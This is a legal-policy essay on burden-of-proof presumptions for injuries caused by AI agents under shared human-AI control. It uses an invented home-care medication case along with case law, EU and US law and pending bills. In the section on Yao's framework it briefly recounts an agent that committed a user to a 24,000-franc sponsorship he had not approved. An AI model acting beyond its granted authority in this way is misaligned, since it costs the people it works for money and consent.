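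Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, raises a related problem, the "perfection tax". If a safety guardrail counted as defective whenever it failed to do what its developer intended, developers would have a reason to promise fewer guardrails. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, given adequate warnings. Under that test, an AI system can cause harm without having malfunctioned.

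The objection is convincing against a presumption that requires only that harm occurred while the system was active. It is much weaker against one that requires an obvious malfunction, because a manufacturer that pays for exploding bottles is not insuring the public against everything. The home-care presumption falls between these two. Requiring the patient to show that the change was wrong for their actual condition would filter out many weak claims, and a doctor could usually testify that it was wrong without examining the model.

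### Presumptions that favour compliant companies

A presumption can also protect the defendant. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as enacted, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If a company complied with the Act's detailed duties and the attorney general's rules, a court would presume it had used reasonable care. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it, so a drafter should check Colorado's current statutes before copying the 2024 text.

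Even in its original form, this presumption would not have affected the home-care patient's claim. It applied only when the attorney general enforced the Act, which gave individuals no right to sue. It also concerned reasonable care, which is not an element of a product liability claim.

Some American product liability statutes give companies that complied with safety rules some protection against injured people's claims. Under section 768.1256 of the Florida Statutes, a court presumes that a product is not defective if the relevant aspect of it complied with safety rules designed to prevent the type of harm that occurred, and if compliance was required to sell the product. If the product broke such a rule, the court presumes that it is defective. Texas has a similar presumption for products that complied with mandatory federal safety standards. A claimant can rebut the Texas presumption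 by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator.

The EU directive is less favorable to companies. Breach of a safety rule triggers a presumption against the manufacturer, but compliance is only one circumstance for the court to consider. A manufacturer is exempt only if it proves that complying with the law made the product defective.

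For AI, the EU's approach seems better for now because many of the rules require documentation and risk management rather than a particular level of safety. A developer could complete every required document and still sell an agent that never checks the date on a medication list. Florida's approach would become more attractive if regulators set specific tests for such failures. A legislature that adopted both kinds of presumption would have to specify which one prevails, since the patient and a compliant developer could each have a presumption in their favor about the same medication change.

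## Which party the presumption should run against

The home-care presumption has so far run against the developer. A legislature could instead apply it to the home-care company as deployer, to the coordinator as human operator, or to everyone who shared control. It can compare these options by asking who could have prevented the harm, who can produce the evidence and who can pay.

| Presumption against | Could it have prevented the harm? | What evidence can it produce? | Can it pay? |
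|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if the model was defective; probably not if the medication list was outdated | Tests and re-runs, but not the list or the screen | Usually, unless it is small or gives its model away |
| Home-care company | Yes, through the list, the agent's permissions and the coordinator's workload | Most surviving records of that afternoon, but little about the model | Often, through insurance |
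| Coordinator | Only if the change waited for approval and the screen gave enough warning | A memory of eight seconds | Rarely |
| All three | At least one of them probably could | Everything that survives | Very probably |

The considerations conflict most when choosing between the developer and the company. A large developer can pay almost any award, but the company holds most of the records. A presumption against only the developer gives the company no reason to promptly find a list that might incriminate it, while a presumption against only the company gives the developer little reason to re-run the model. The conflict mostly disappears when the company runs a downloaded model itself, because it then controls both the agent and the records.

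A defendant's ability to pay is the weakest reason for a presumption against it, because wealth is not evidence that the defendant caused an injury. Compulsory insurance deals with unpaid judgments more directly. Still, if the presumption runs against a coordinator with no savings or insurance, the patient could win a judgment and be unable to collect it.

The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That principle is reasonable when the misuse is clear. In the home-care case, however, nobody knows whether the company gave the agent an outdated list, so the result depends on which party has the burden of proof.

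### The unconscious patient and the two hunters

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is one of two California decisions that are the usual starting point for claims against a group. Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles there later wasted away. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, and the trial judge ended the case. The Supreme Court of California reversed, holding that everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the equipment that might have injured him, had to meet an inference of negligence by explaining what they had done.

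At the retrial, every defendant except the hospital's owner testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge ruled against all of them anyway, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1949.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun had fired the pellet. The chance was 50 percent for each, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that his shot had not caused the injury: "it should rest with them each to absolve himself if he can".

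Like the home-care patient, Ybarra could not observe what went wrong, and the defendants knew more than anyone else. Requiring all of them to explain what happened stops each from staying silent while the claim fails for lack of proof. But Ybarra's doctors and nurses could report what they had seen, whereas nobody at the developer was watching the agent at 14:02:10. A model's later account of its own reasons is also unreliable, so a rule for teams of humans and AIs should require records more than explanations. Ybarra's injury was also stronger evidence of carelessness, since removing an appendix does not normally damage a shoulder. Many American courts have refused to extend the decision beyond medical teams, which owe their patient a shared duty of care.

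A more serious difference is that the plaintiff in *Summers* had proved both hunters careless before the court shifted the burden, while the home-care patient has not proved anyone careless. If the patient could show that the company supplied an outdated list and that the coordinator ignored a prominent warning, *Summers* would be a good precedent for requiring both to disprove causation. It does not support requiring a coordinator who may have done nothing wrong to disprove anything.

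Shifting the burden to each defendant may not help the patient. In the earlier invented figures, the chance of having caused the harm was 40 percent for the developer, 35 percent for the company and 25 percent for the coordinator. If each had to prove that it probably did not cause the harm, the developer could point to a 60 percent chance that someone else did, the company to 65 percent and the coordinator to 75 percent. A literal reading of the rule would release all three, although the jury is certain that one of them was responsible. The two hunters could not avoid liability this way because the odds were even, so neither could prove that he probably did not cause the harm.

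A burden-shifting presumption against the developer alone has the same gap, since a developer that is 40 percent likely to be responsible has met its burden. A drafter can close the gap by requiring defendants to rebut the presumption with evidence about their own part, such as proof that the list was current, and not merely by pointing to the number of other suspects.

### Operators who cannot clear themselves

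A presumption against everyone would include the coordinator, who may be innocent and unable to show it. The coordinator can testify that the screen showed a routine request, but the company has the screen. In the *Ybarra* retrial, some of the defendants who lost were probably blameless, and their testimony did not save them.

German traffic law presumes that the human operator is at fault and puts the burden of disproving it on them. Under section 18 of the Road Traffic Act, the driver is liable for injury in the car's operation unless they prove that they were not at fault.

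The presumption still applies when the car was driving itself. Under section 1a, a person who activates and uses a highly or fully automated driving function remains the driver. Section 1b lets drivers look away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them to or when the need is obvious. The driver can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that the system was in control, had not requested a takeover and had given no other sign of trouble. The handoff data that section 63a requires should establish the first two points. If that data is lost, the driver may be unable to escape liability for a manoeuvre the system performed.

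In practice this is less harsh than it sounds, because the car's keeper is usually liable without fault and compulsory insurance covers both the keeper and the driver. The insurer can pay the victim and then pursue the manufacturer. A home-care coordinator may have no comparable insurance, so copying section 18 alone could put heavy losses on individual workers. When Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021, it did not extend section 18's presumption to their remote supervisors, whose job is closer to the coordinator's than a driver's is.

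The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in the coordinator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, when a system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and its maker.

The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators faulted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for looking at a phone, and Uber for its safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case supports Elish only in part because Vasquez was also at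 fault, but she alone received a criminal penalty even though Uber's choices had contributed to the crash.

Courts do not always accept that a human check moves responsibility away from a company. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves. A coordinator whose job is to check has a stronger duty than someone doing a web search, but in both cases it matters whether the person could realistically have checked.

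The better default is to presume nothing against the human operator. The patient could still prove that the coordinator was careless, for example by showing that the screen displayed a clear warning. This default would only slightly weaken the coordinator's incentive to read the screen, because the employer decides how many approvals a coordinator must handle in a shift.

### What current American proposals would change

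California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence (Yao, *Acting with AI*, 2026). Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The home-care developer could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it could blame an outdated list. AB 316 contains no presumption, so the patient would have the burden of proof.

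Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That is strict liability, not a presumption, so a claimant would ordinarily still have to prove causation.

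Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that operators and developers would face criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and developers if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

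The developer's test looks easier for a claimant to meet than the one Hawley first announced, which Roll Call described as liability for reckless design. None of the main provisions 葉 lists is a presumption. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the home-care patient.

Under the AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, developers could face product liability claims, and deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications. But a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This rule sensibly protects claimants against a bankrupt developer, but in the home-care case it could remove the defendant with the most records. The patient could still demand documents from the company, but it would no longer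 lose anything by failing to find them.

Under S. 5051, a Senate bill on consumer AI agents, certification by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The presumption would help the certified company rather than injured people.

Outside Congress, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It explicitly exempts deployers and end users. The home-care injury, though serious, would not count as catastrophic under the bill.

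### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao proposes that courts classify the particular step that caused harm instead of choosing one responsible party for the whole incident. The framework distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- In *pure tool use*, the human controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
- In *collaborative planning*, either the human sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent makes a recommendation and the human carries it out.
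- In *autonomous drift*, the agent leaves any plan the human endorsed, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed this.

In one of Yao's examples of collaborative planning, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. It was pursuing Heyneman's goal by a means he had not approved. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods are generally not the client's responsibility. Liability could then fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such a commitment without asking him.

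To classify a step, a court would check the log for a human goal and a chain of actions connecting that goal to the step. It would also ask whether the agent had permission and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

If the home-care change took effect at 14:02:10, the agent chose the means and crossed such a boundary before anyone confirmed it, which suggests that the developer or the company is at fault. If the change waited for approval, the agent made a recommendation and the coordinator carried it out. The coordinator would share the fault if the screen showed the agent's uncertainty and recommended a check. If the screen hid the uncertainty, the developer would bear more of the fault.

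Which of these analyses applies depends on the missing log entry. Yao suggests that incomplete logs could justify shifting the burden to whichever party controlled the logging. This is the most useful part of the framework for someone drafting a presumption, because it assigns the burden based on control of the records rather than a party's job title. The rule for drift is less convincing, because a deployer's badly written instructions could also send an agent off course, and the developer should not automatically be held liable for that. Yao also acknowledges that the framework has not been tested against court decisions.

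### A split rule for the home-care case

A simpler rule would make each party answer for the period and the records it controlled. The patient would first prove the same two basic facts as before. The court would then apply these presumptions:

| Period | Who answers | What the court presumes | How that party can rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14:02:10 | Company | A faulty list or setting led to the change | Produce the list and settings and show that they were correct |
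| From 14:02:10 to 14:02:41 | Developer | A defect in the agent led to the change | Re-run the same version on the recorded inputs, or offer other evidence about how it behaves |
| From 14:02:41 to 14:02:49 | Company | The coordinator had no fair chance to stop the change | Produce the screen and the times when the request appeared and the change took effect |

No presumption runs against the coordinator. The company goes first because the developer cannot run a fair test without the list and settings. If the company cannot produce them and the developer has no copy, the presumption against the company stands and the one against the developer does not apply. The patient could still try to prove a defect without a presumption.

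Suppose the company finds its backup, which shows that the list and settings were correct. This clears the company for the first period. In the invented figures, ruling out the company's 35 percent leaves 40 for the developer and 25 for the coordinator. If their relative odds stay the same, the chance that a defect caused the injury rises to 40 out of 65, or about 62 percent. The patient could then win against the developer even while bearing the burden of persuasion.

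If the list was outdated and a re-run shows that it led to the change, the company will probably be liable. The developer might be liable too if the patient proves that a safe agent would have checked the list's date.

Finally, suppose the change waited for approval but the company kept no copy of the screen. The company could not then reduce its responsibility by arguing that the coordinator should have noticed the danger. This matters most when the coordinator works for an outside agency, because the company would otherwise have a reason to blame someone it does not employ.

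The rule's periods overlap, since a developer may have designed the approval screen months earlier. A statute should therefore assign each record to the party that could have made the system keep it, or to both if either could. The rule would also cost small deployers money, but it seems fairer than a presumption against all three parties because each can prepare for the questions it will have to answer.

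### Percentage shares and contracts

Even with a split rule, somebody has to decide how much each party pays. Most American states let juries assign each party a percentage of the fault. These percentages differ from the odds in the invented example, because a 40 percent chance that a defect was the sole cause does not mean that the developer bears 40 percent of the blame. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility for a crash that the driver had also helped cause.

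If neither the developer nor the company rebuts its presumption, a jury may have no evidence for dividing the fault between them. The statute should set a default, such as equal shares unless one of them proves a different division is right. The presumptions should also benefit only the injured person, because in a later dispute between the developer and the company, each has its own records and ordinary burdens of proof are adequate.

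State law also determines who bears the loss when a party cannot pay. Suppose the patient's losses are $600,000, and the jury assigns 50 percent to the developer, 40 percent to the company and 10 percent to a coordinator who has no money. If each owes only its own share, the patient collects $540,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the full amount from either the developer or the company, and whichever pays must then try to recover the others' shares.

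The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, allows joint and several liability, with shares based on each party's actual contribution to the harm. This combination suits a split rule because a patient who could not find out what went wrong should not also bear the risk that one defendant is bankrupt.

A contract can undo much of this. An agreement between the developer and the company does not bind the patient, but it can determine which of the two ultimately bears the loss. Suppose the company has promised to reimburse the developer for any claim. The developer fails to save the version of the model involved, cannot rebut the presumption and pays the patient $600,000. The company must then reimburse the developer, so the developer loses nothing by failing to keep the evidence.

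According to a summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), its model bill would void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* also has a title on unconscionable limits on liability. A complete ban would prevent some reasonable bargains, such as a company's promise to cover claims caused by its own outdated lists. A narrower rule would enforce these contracts except where they let a party pass on a loss caused by its own failure to keep records.

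## When records are missing or withheld

The patient in the home-care case knows that part of the log is missing but not why. The gap has four likely explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened to the record | Home-care example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made it | The software never saved a copy of the approval screen | A duty to record |
| The company deleted it on schedule | The company erases logs after 30 days, and the patient complained after six weeks | At most, a permissive inference |
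| The company lost it through carelessness | An employee overwrote the only copy during an upgrade | A rebuttable presumption |
| The company is withholding it | The company has the log but tells the court that it doesn't | A sanction |

The law has to require companies to keep logs before it penalises them for missing ones. If it penalised only companies that lose their logs, a company's safest policy would be not to keep any.

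Routine deletion is weak evidence of what a log contained, because the company erased thousands of harmless entries at the same time. A jury could reasonably be more suspicious if the company had cut its retention period from 90 days to seven after the first complaints. A company that knows a patient may sue and still lets the deletion go ahead is careless or worse.

Since the patient can't tell which explanation is true, the company should have to explain the gap.

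### The missing surgical notes in *Valcin*

The leading American example of a presumption based on missing records is the Supreme Court of Florida's *Public Health Trust of Dade Cty. v. Valcin* (1987). Gregoria Valcin had a sterilisation operation at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami. A year and a half later, she nearly died when an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, ruptured.

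Valcin and her husband sued the hospital, partly for negligent surgery. Their only medical expert could not say whether the surgeon had fallen below accepted standards or whether any such failure had caused the pregnancy. The trial judge therefore ended the case without a trial.

An appeals court thought the hospital was partly responsible for the expert's difficulty. A surgeon's operative note normally describes the procedure in great detail, and Valcin's file had no adequate note. The court ruled that the hospital first had to prove that nobody had deliberately omitted or removed the record. If it succeeded, the court would presume that the surgery was negligent, but the hospital could rebut that presumption. If it failed, the presumption would be irrebuttable and Valcin would win on liability.

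The Supreme Court rejected the irrebuttable presumption because it violated due process by giving the hospital no chance to show that the surgery was done carefully. The presumption was also unnecessary, because judges could already punish deliberate interference with records, and a jury could infer that the hidden notes contained signs of negligence. An AI statute that conclusively presumed a defect whenever a log was missing would be open to the same due process objection.

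The court kept the rebuttable presumption but attached conditions:

- The record must be essential to the issue. A missing surgical note may have no bearing on whether a patient gave informed consent, for example.
- The record must be missing or inadequate because of the defendant's negligence.
- The claimant must satisfy the judge that its absence hinders the claimant from making a basic case.

The court then had to choose between Florida's two kinds of presumption. It reasoned that a bursting-bubble presumption would not help a patient like Valcin, because it would disappear once the surgeon and staff testified from memory that the operation went properly. No useful inference would remain, since a surgeon who writes poor notes may still operate carefully. With no other evidence of negligence, the judge would probably direct a verdict for the hospital.

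The court therefore chose a burden-shifting presumption, which would get the question of negligence to a jury and encourage hospitals to keep adequate notes. The opinion sometimes refers to a shift in the burden of "producing evidence", but its reasoning and the statute it cites make clear that it meant the burden of proof. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the note was inadequate and whether this had hindered Valcin.

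*Valcin* is persuasive because its argument rests on fairness and incentives, not on the claim that a missing note proves bad surgery. The drawback is that a hospital that operated carefully but lost the note may have to pay.

### Applying *Valcin* to the home-care log

Suppose the patient sues the home-care company for negligence. The court needs the missing entry and the screen to decide whether the coordinator had a fair chance to stop the change. Their absence makes the patient's case harder to prove unless the coordinator's tablet kept a copy.

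The company's negligence is the hardest condition to meet. Overwriting the only copy of the log during an upgrade would probably count as negligence, but it is less clear that never saving the screen would. The hospital in *Valcin* had a statutory duty to keep surgical records, whereas the main logging duties for AI systems in Europe do not apply yet and would not expressly cover the screen. A legislature that wants *Valcin* to work for AI must first specify which records companies have to keep.

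If the patient meets all three conditions, the company must persuade the jury that it handled the change carefully. The coordinator's testimony that the screen looked routine would defeat a bursting-bubble presumption, but it might well not be enough to persuade the jury here.

The presumption should not extend to the developer if only the company lost the log. Similarly, the Supreme Court of Florida thought hospitals should not generally be held responsible for missing notes by surgeons who are independent contractors. Jackson Memorial was different because it employed the surgeon, who was personally immune from the suit.

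In *Valcin*, the court described a presumption that the surgery was negligent but did not explain whether the hospital would also have to prove that the negligence did not cause the pregnancy. The missing home-care entry bears on both fault and causation, so legislators who want to presume both should name both in the statute.

### Why Federal Rule 37(e) does little about careless loss

In 2005 the Florida Supreme Court applied *Valcin* outside medicine, to a customer's claim of injury from a collapsed shopping cart that the store no longer had. Electronic records are more difficult because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed their loss in federal lawsuits since 2015.

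The rule applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data it should have kept for actual or expected litigation, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss.

The judge may impose the harshest measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, which requires more than gross negligence. These measures are presuming that the lost data was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, and deciding the whole case against the party.

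Suppose the home-care company overwrote its log a week after the injury, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) would provide no remedy. If the company overwrote the log after receiving a letter from the patient's lawyer, the judge could let the jury hear about the loss. But without proof of intent, the judge could not instruct the jurors to hold the missing contents against the company. The patient would still have the burden of persuasion, without the log entry needed to meet it.

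The rule's drafters reasonably argued that a party that destroys data on purpose probably expected the data to hurt it, while data lost by accident could have helped either side. *Valcin* accepts much the same point about surgical notes. The rule and *Valcin* differ on who should bear the risk when nobody knows what the record contained, and *Valcin* has the better answer for records that only one party could have protected.

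A drafter cannot assume that a state presumption would survive in federal court. According to the committee's note, Rule 37(e) prevents judges from relying on state law to decide when to use the measures it covers. A presumption that the company was negligent is different from a presumption that its lost log was unfavourable, but a federal judge might consider the difference too small to matter. Florida has since adopted a similar rule for electronic data in its own courts, so *Valcin* may not apply to a lost log even there. The safest approach is to make keeping the record a duty under the liability statute, and the presumption a consequence of breaching it.

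### Disclosure under the EU directive

The European Union's product liability directive is stricter with defendants that have evidence and don't produce it. Article 9 allows a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible to ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to disclose it, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to prove that the failure was deliberate.

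The home-care patient's surviving log entry and medical evidence would probably make the claim plausible. The developer might then have to disclose the model version, its settings and any prompts it had kept. After considering the cost and effort, the court could also require the developer to present this material in an easily understandable form. According to the recitals, disclosure can include new documents the defendant creates by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A readable timeline would fit that description, but re-running the model probably would not, because it would generate new evidence.

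A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything, because it no longer has them at its disposal. If it had kept the logs and refused to hand them over, it would face the presumption in Article 10(2)(a). Without a duty to keep records, the presumption could therefore give developers a reason to delete logs early.

The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the patient sues only the developer, Article 9 does not apply to the medication list on the home-care company's server. It does not specify whether very late disclosure counts as a failure to disclose. The presumption covers only the defect, so the patient would still have to prove causation or rely on another of the directive's presumptions.

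### Article 3 of the withdrawn directive

Article 3 of the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have partly filled the gap on evidence held by third parties. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep, explain that it would have covered commercial and public users of high-risk AI systems as well as developers. Someone considering a lawsuit could have asked a court for evidence before filing, if the claim was plausible and the developer or user had already refused a request. During a lawsuit, the court could have ordered developers or users other than the defendant to supply evidence that the defendant could not.

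A defendant that disobeyed the order would have faced a rebuttable presumption that it had breached its duty of care. This would have been a presumption of fault, whereas the presumption under Article 10(2)(a) is that the product is defective.

Early access would have helped the home-care patient decide whether to sue the developer, the company or neither. Kullas and Harta argue that it would also have discouraged weak claims. They suggest considering the same right for AI systems that are not high-risk, because evidence about them is just as hard to obtain.

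In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua criticise Article 3 for covering too little technical evidence. In their reading, it covered only evidence of whether a company had complied with the AI Act, for example by assessing risks and arranging human oversight, and did not extend to source code, audit logs or reverse-engineering. A court would therefore have learned whether the company followed the rules, but not necessarily what caused the harm.

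This criticism may go too far on logs, because Article 3 referred generally to relevant evidence about the system suspected of causing harm. It is stronger on testing, because a developer could hand over every compliance document for the home-care agent without letting anyone run the model on the outdated medication list. A new disclosure rule should expressly let an independent expert test the same version of the model.

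### Late production in the Coral Gables case

A Florida lawsuit against Tesla shows how slowly sanctions can work. It concerns a crash near Coral Gables that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. The question is whether a suspension failure let the car's underside hit the road and ignite the battery. The lawsuit is separate from *Benavides*, the federal Autopilot case.

In November 2023, Judge Michael Robinson ordered Tesla to produce records of tests on speed bumps and uneven surfaces. Tesla's lawyer said the company had already produced everything, and it produced no more test documents over the following year. In March 2025, five days before a scheduled deposition, it handed over 8,100 pages. They included a test that the judge found substantially similar to the crest in the road where Garcia crashed.

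In June 2025, Tesla's lawyers wrote that they had not located any "test incident reports", which Tesla's own procedures required. According to Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*, the company had thousands of pages of them, and a Tesla witness testified that people could find them by clicking hyperlinks. Four days before the sanctions hearing in July, Tesla produced about 123,000 pages without file names or metadata (information such as dates and authors). Robinson found that Tesla had intentionally removed these details to make the documents harder to use.

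In October 2025, Robinson ruled that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders. The Florida rule quoted in his order, which CleanTechnica reproduces, would have let him treat disputed facts as proved. He instead ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs, and warned that further violations could lead to an adverse jury instruction or the loss of its defences. The next month he postponed the trial and said he would appoint a magistrate to handle the disputes, as Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Fatal Crash Trial Delayed Over Discovery Disputes*.

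In 2026, Alcala's family asked for sanctions that would end the case, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog very hostile to Tesla, reports that in August the magistrate declined to recommend those sanctions but recommended an adverse jury instruction and more costs. Tesla's lawyer admitted to copying errors and misunderstandings but denied that the company had intentionally withheld anything.

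Courts sometimes go further. In a separate dispute over a Solar Roof, a judge held Tesla liable for fraud after the company repeatedly failed to disclose evidence, leaving only damages for trial, according to *Tesla Held Liable for Fraud in Solar Roof Lawsuit After Sanctions* (2026).

In the Coral Gables case, almost three years passed between the first order on test records and a recommendation that might affect the verdict. A home-care patient with a modest claim probably could not afford to litigate for that long. A presumption that applied automatically after a fixed deadline would be quicker and would not require proof of what the company's lawyers intended. The judge should be able to extend the deadline for an honest mistake, and should treat a mass of unusable files as a failure to disclose.

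### Privacy, trade secrets and storage costs

The privacy objection is serious because home-care logs contain details of people's illnesses. The EU directive leaves data protection law unaffected, so it does not permit companies to keep everything forever. A reasonable rule would let a company delete logs after a set period, provided it preserved the relevant ones as soon as it learned of an injury. A company that followed this rule would face no presumption. An expert comparing the coordinator's approvals that day would need the times and the length of each request, but not the other patients' names.

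Trade secrecy is a weaker objection here. The medication list, the screen and the handoff times reveal little about how the developer built its model. Weights and training records are more sensitive, but the European Union's directive already lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings or use redacted versions. A court could also let an expert run the model on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

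The cost of storage depends on the type of record. Suppose the agent takes ten actions a day for each of 2,000 patients, and the text for each action, including what the screen displayed, takes 50 kilobytes. A year of logs would be about 365 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for a year would cost less than $100. Continuous video from a fleet of cars would cost far more, which is a good reason to save only the minutes around a crash. For text logs, the larger expense is probably securing the records and finding the right ones when a court asks for them.

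## Choosing between the two effects

What counts as an undecided jury and how many records survive both affect how often the choice between a bursting-bubble and a burden-shifting presumption changes the result.

### When the jury cannot settle on a number

Suppose the jurors in the home-care case could put an exact probability on the claim that a defect caused the injury. At 51 percent the patient would win under either rule, and at 49 percent the developer would. Moving the burden of persuasion would change the result only at exactly 50 percent. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that if the probability can take any value, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

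Courts and lawyers still care a great deal about ties. Kaplow suggests that jurors may treat a range of close cases as too close to decide, so a claimant with the burden of proof might in practice need a probability of about 55 percent. If that range is symmetrical, a developer with the burden would also need 55 percent, and the claimant would win at anything above 45 percent. The two rules would then produce different outcomes in every case between 45 and 55 percent.

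Missing records can make the band much wider. Suppose the jurors think the chance of a defect is 65 percent if the change took effect at 14:02:10, and 35 percent if it waited for the coordinator's approval. With the missing log entry, they would know which figure to use. Without it, they can only place the chance between 35 and 65 percent, so whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses. A band of 55 to 75 percent would not leave the outcome to the burden, because all of it is above 50.

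To weigh the two possibilities and arrive at a single number, the jurors would need to know how often the agent's changes wait for approval, and that information may be missing too. If they guessed, a slightly different guess could reverse the verdict.

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that "more likely than not" should mean a comparison of probabilities rather than a fixed threshold of 50 percent. Under that test, the jurors here would still need the missing entry to tell which side's account was more probable.

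### A thousand incidents

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents in which an AI system and a human shared control, and each leads to a claim against the developer. The system was at fault in 400 and the human in 600. Records are complete in 60 percent of each group, and complete records always show which was at fault. That leaves 400 incidents that no jury can decide, 160 in which the system was at fault and 240 in which the human was.

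Under the bursting-bubble rule, if the developers always produce enough evidence to remove the presumption, the claimants lose all 400 undecidable cases, including 160 valid claims. If the developers bear the burden of persuasion, the claimants win all 400, and 240 of those awards are wrong. On these figures, the bursting-bubble rule produces fewer errors.

The comparison changes if the heavier burden leads developers to keep better records. The number of wrong awards is 600 multiplied by the share of incidents with incomplete records, so it falls below 160 once records are complete in more than about 73 percent of incidents.

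The table shows results under different assumptions. Its last column shows how complete the records must be for burden-shifting to make fewer errors than a bursting-bubble rule under which records do not improve.

| Change to the example | Valid claims that fail (bursting-bubble) | Wrong awards (burden-shifting) | Completeness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 240 | 73 percent |
| System at fault in 200 incidents | 80 | 320 | 90 percent |
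| System at fault in 500 | 200 | 200 | Just over 60 percent |
| System at fault in 600 | 240 | 160 | No improvement needed |
| Records complete in 40 percent of the system's incidents and 70 percent of the human's | 240 | 180 | No improvement needed |

The last row, where developers tend to lose the records that would count against them, favours burden-shifting even though the human is still at fault in most incidents.

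Some other assumptions matter less. If developers burst the bubble in only three-quarters of the undecidable cases, 120 valid claims would fail and 60 awards would be wrong, a total of 180 errors. Burden-shifting would then need 70 percent completeness to do better. If complete records led to the wrong result 5 percent of the time, burden-shifting would need about 75 percent.

The example also counts each error equally. A legislature might think it worse to leave an injured person unpaid than to make a company pay for someone else's mistake. If it considered the unpaid claim more than one and a half times as bad, it would prefer burden-shifting even without better records.

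If records became 73 percent complete for some other reason, such as a legal duty to keep logs, only about 107 valid claims would fail under a bursting-bubble rule. Burden-shifting therefore has the advantage only if it produces better records than the alternatives would.

The example also assumes that juries do not know the overall figures. If juries knew that the system was at fault in 40 percent of the undecidable incidents, and used that as the probability of fault in each case, they would find for the developer under either rule, and 160 valid claims would fail. Juries will rarely have such a figure, but a developer might try to estimate one, which is another reason for a burden-shifting statute to require evidence about the particular incident.

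### The access-to-evidence argument

The usual argument for putting the burden on the developer has three premises:

1. The defendant has the evidence.
2. The defendant can produce it more cheaply than the claimant.
3. The defendant will produce it only if silence is costly.

In the home-care case, the developer holds only part of the evidence, and some of the rest may not exist. The premise that developers possess the evidence is therefore true only of particular records, and it supports placing a burden on the developer only on the points those records could settle.

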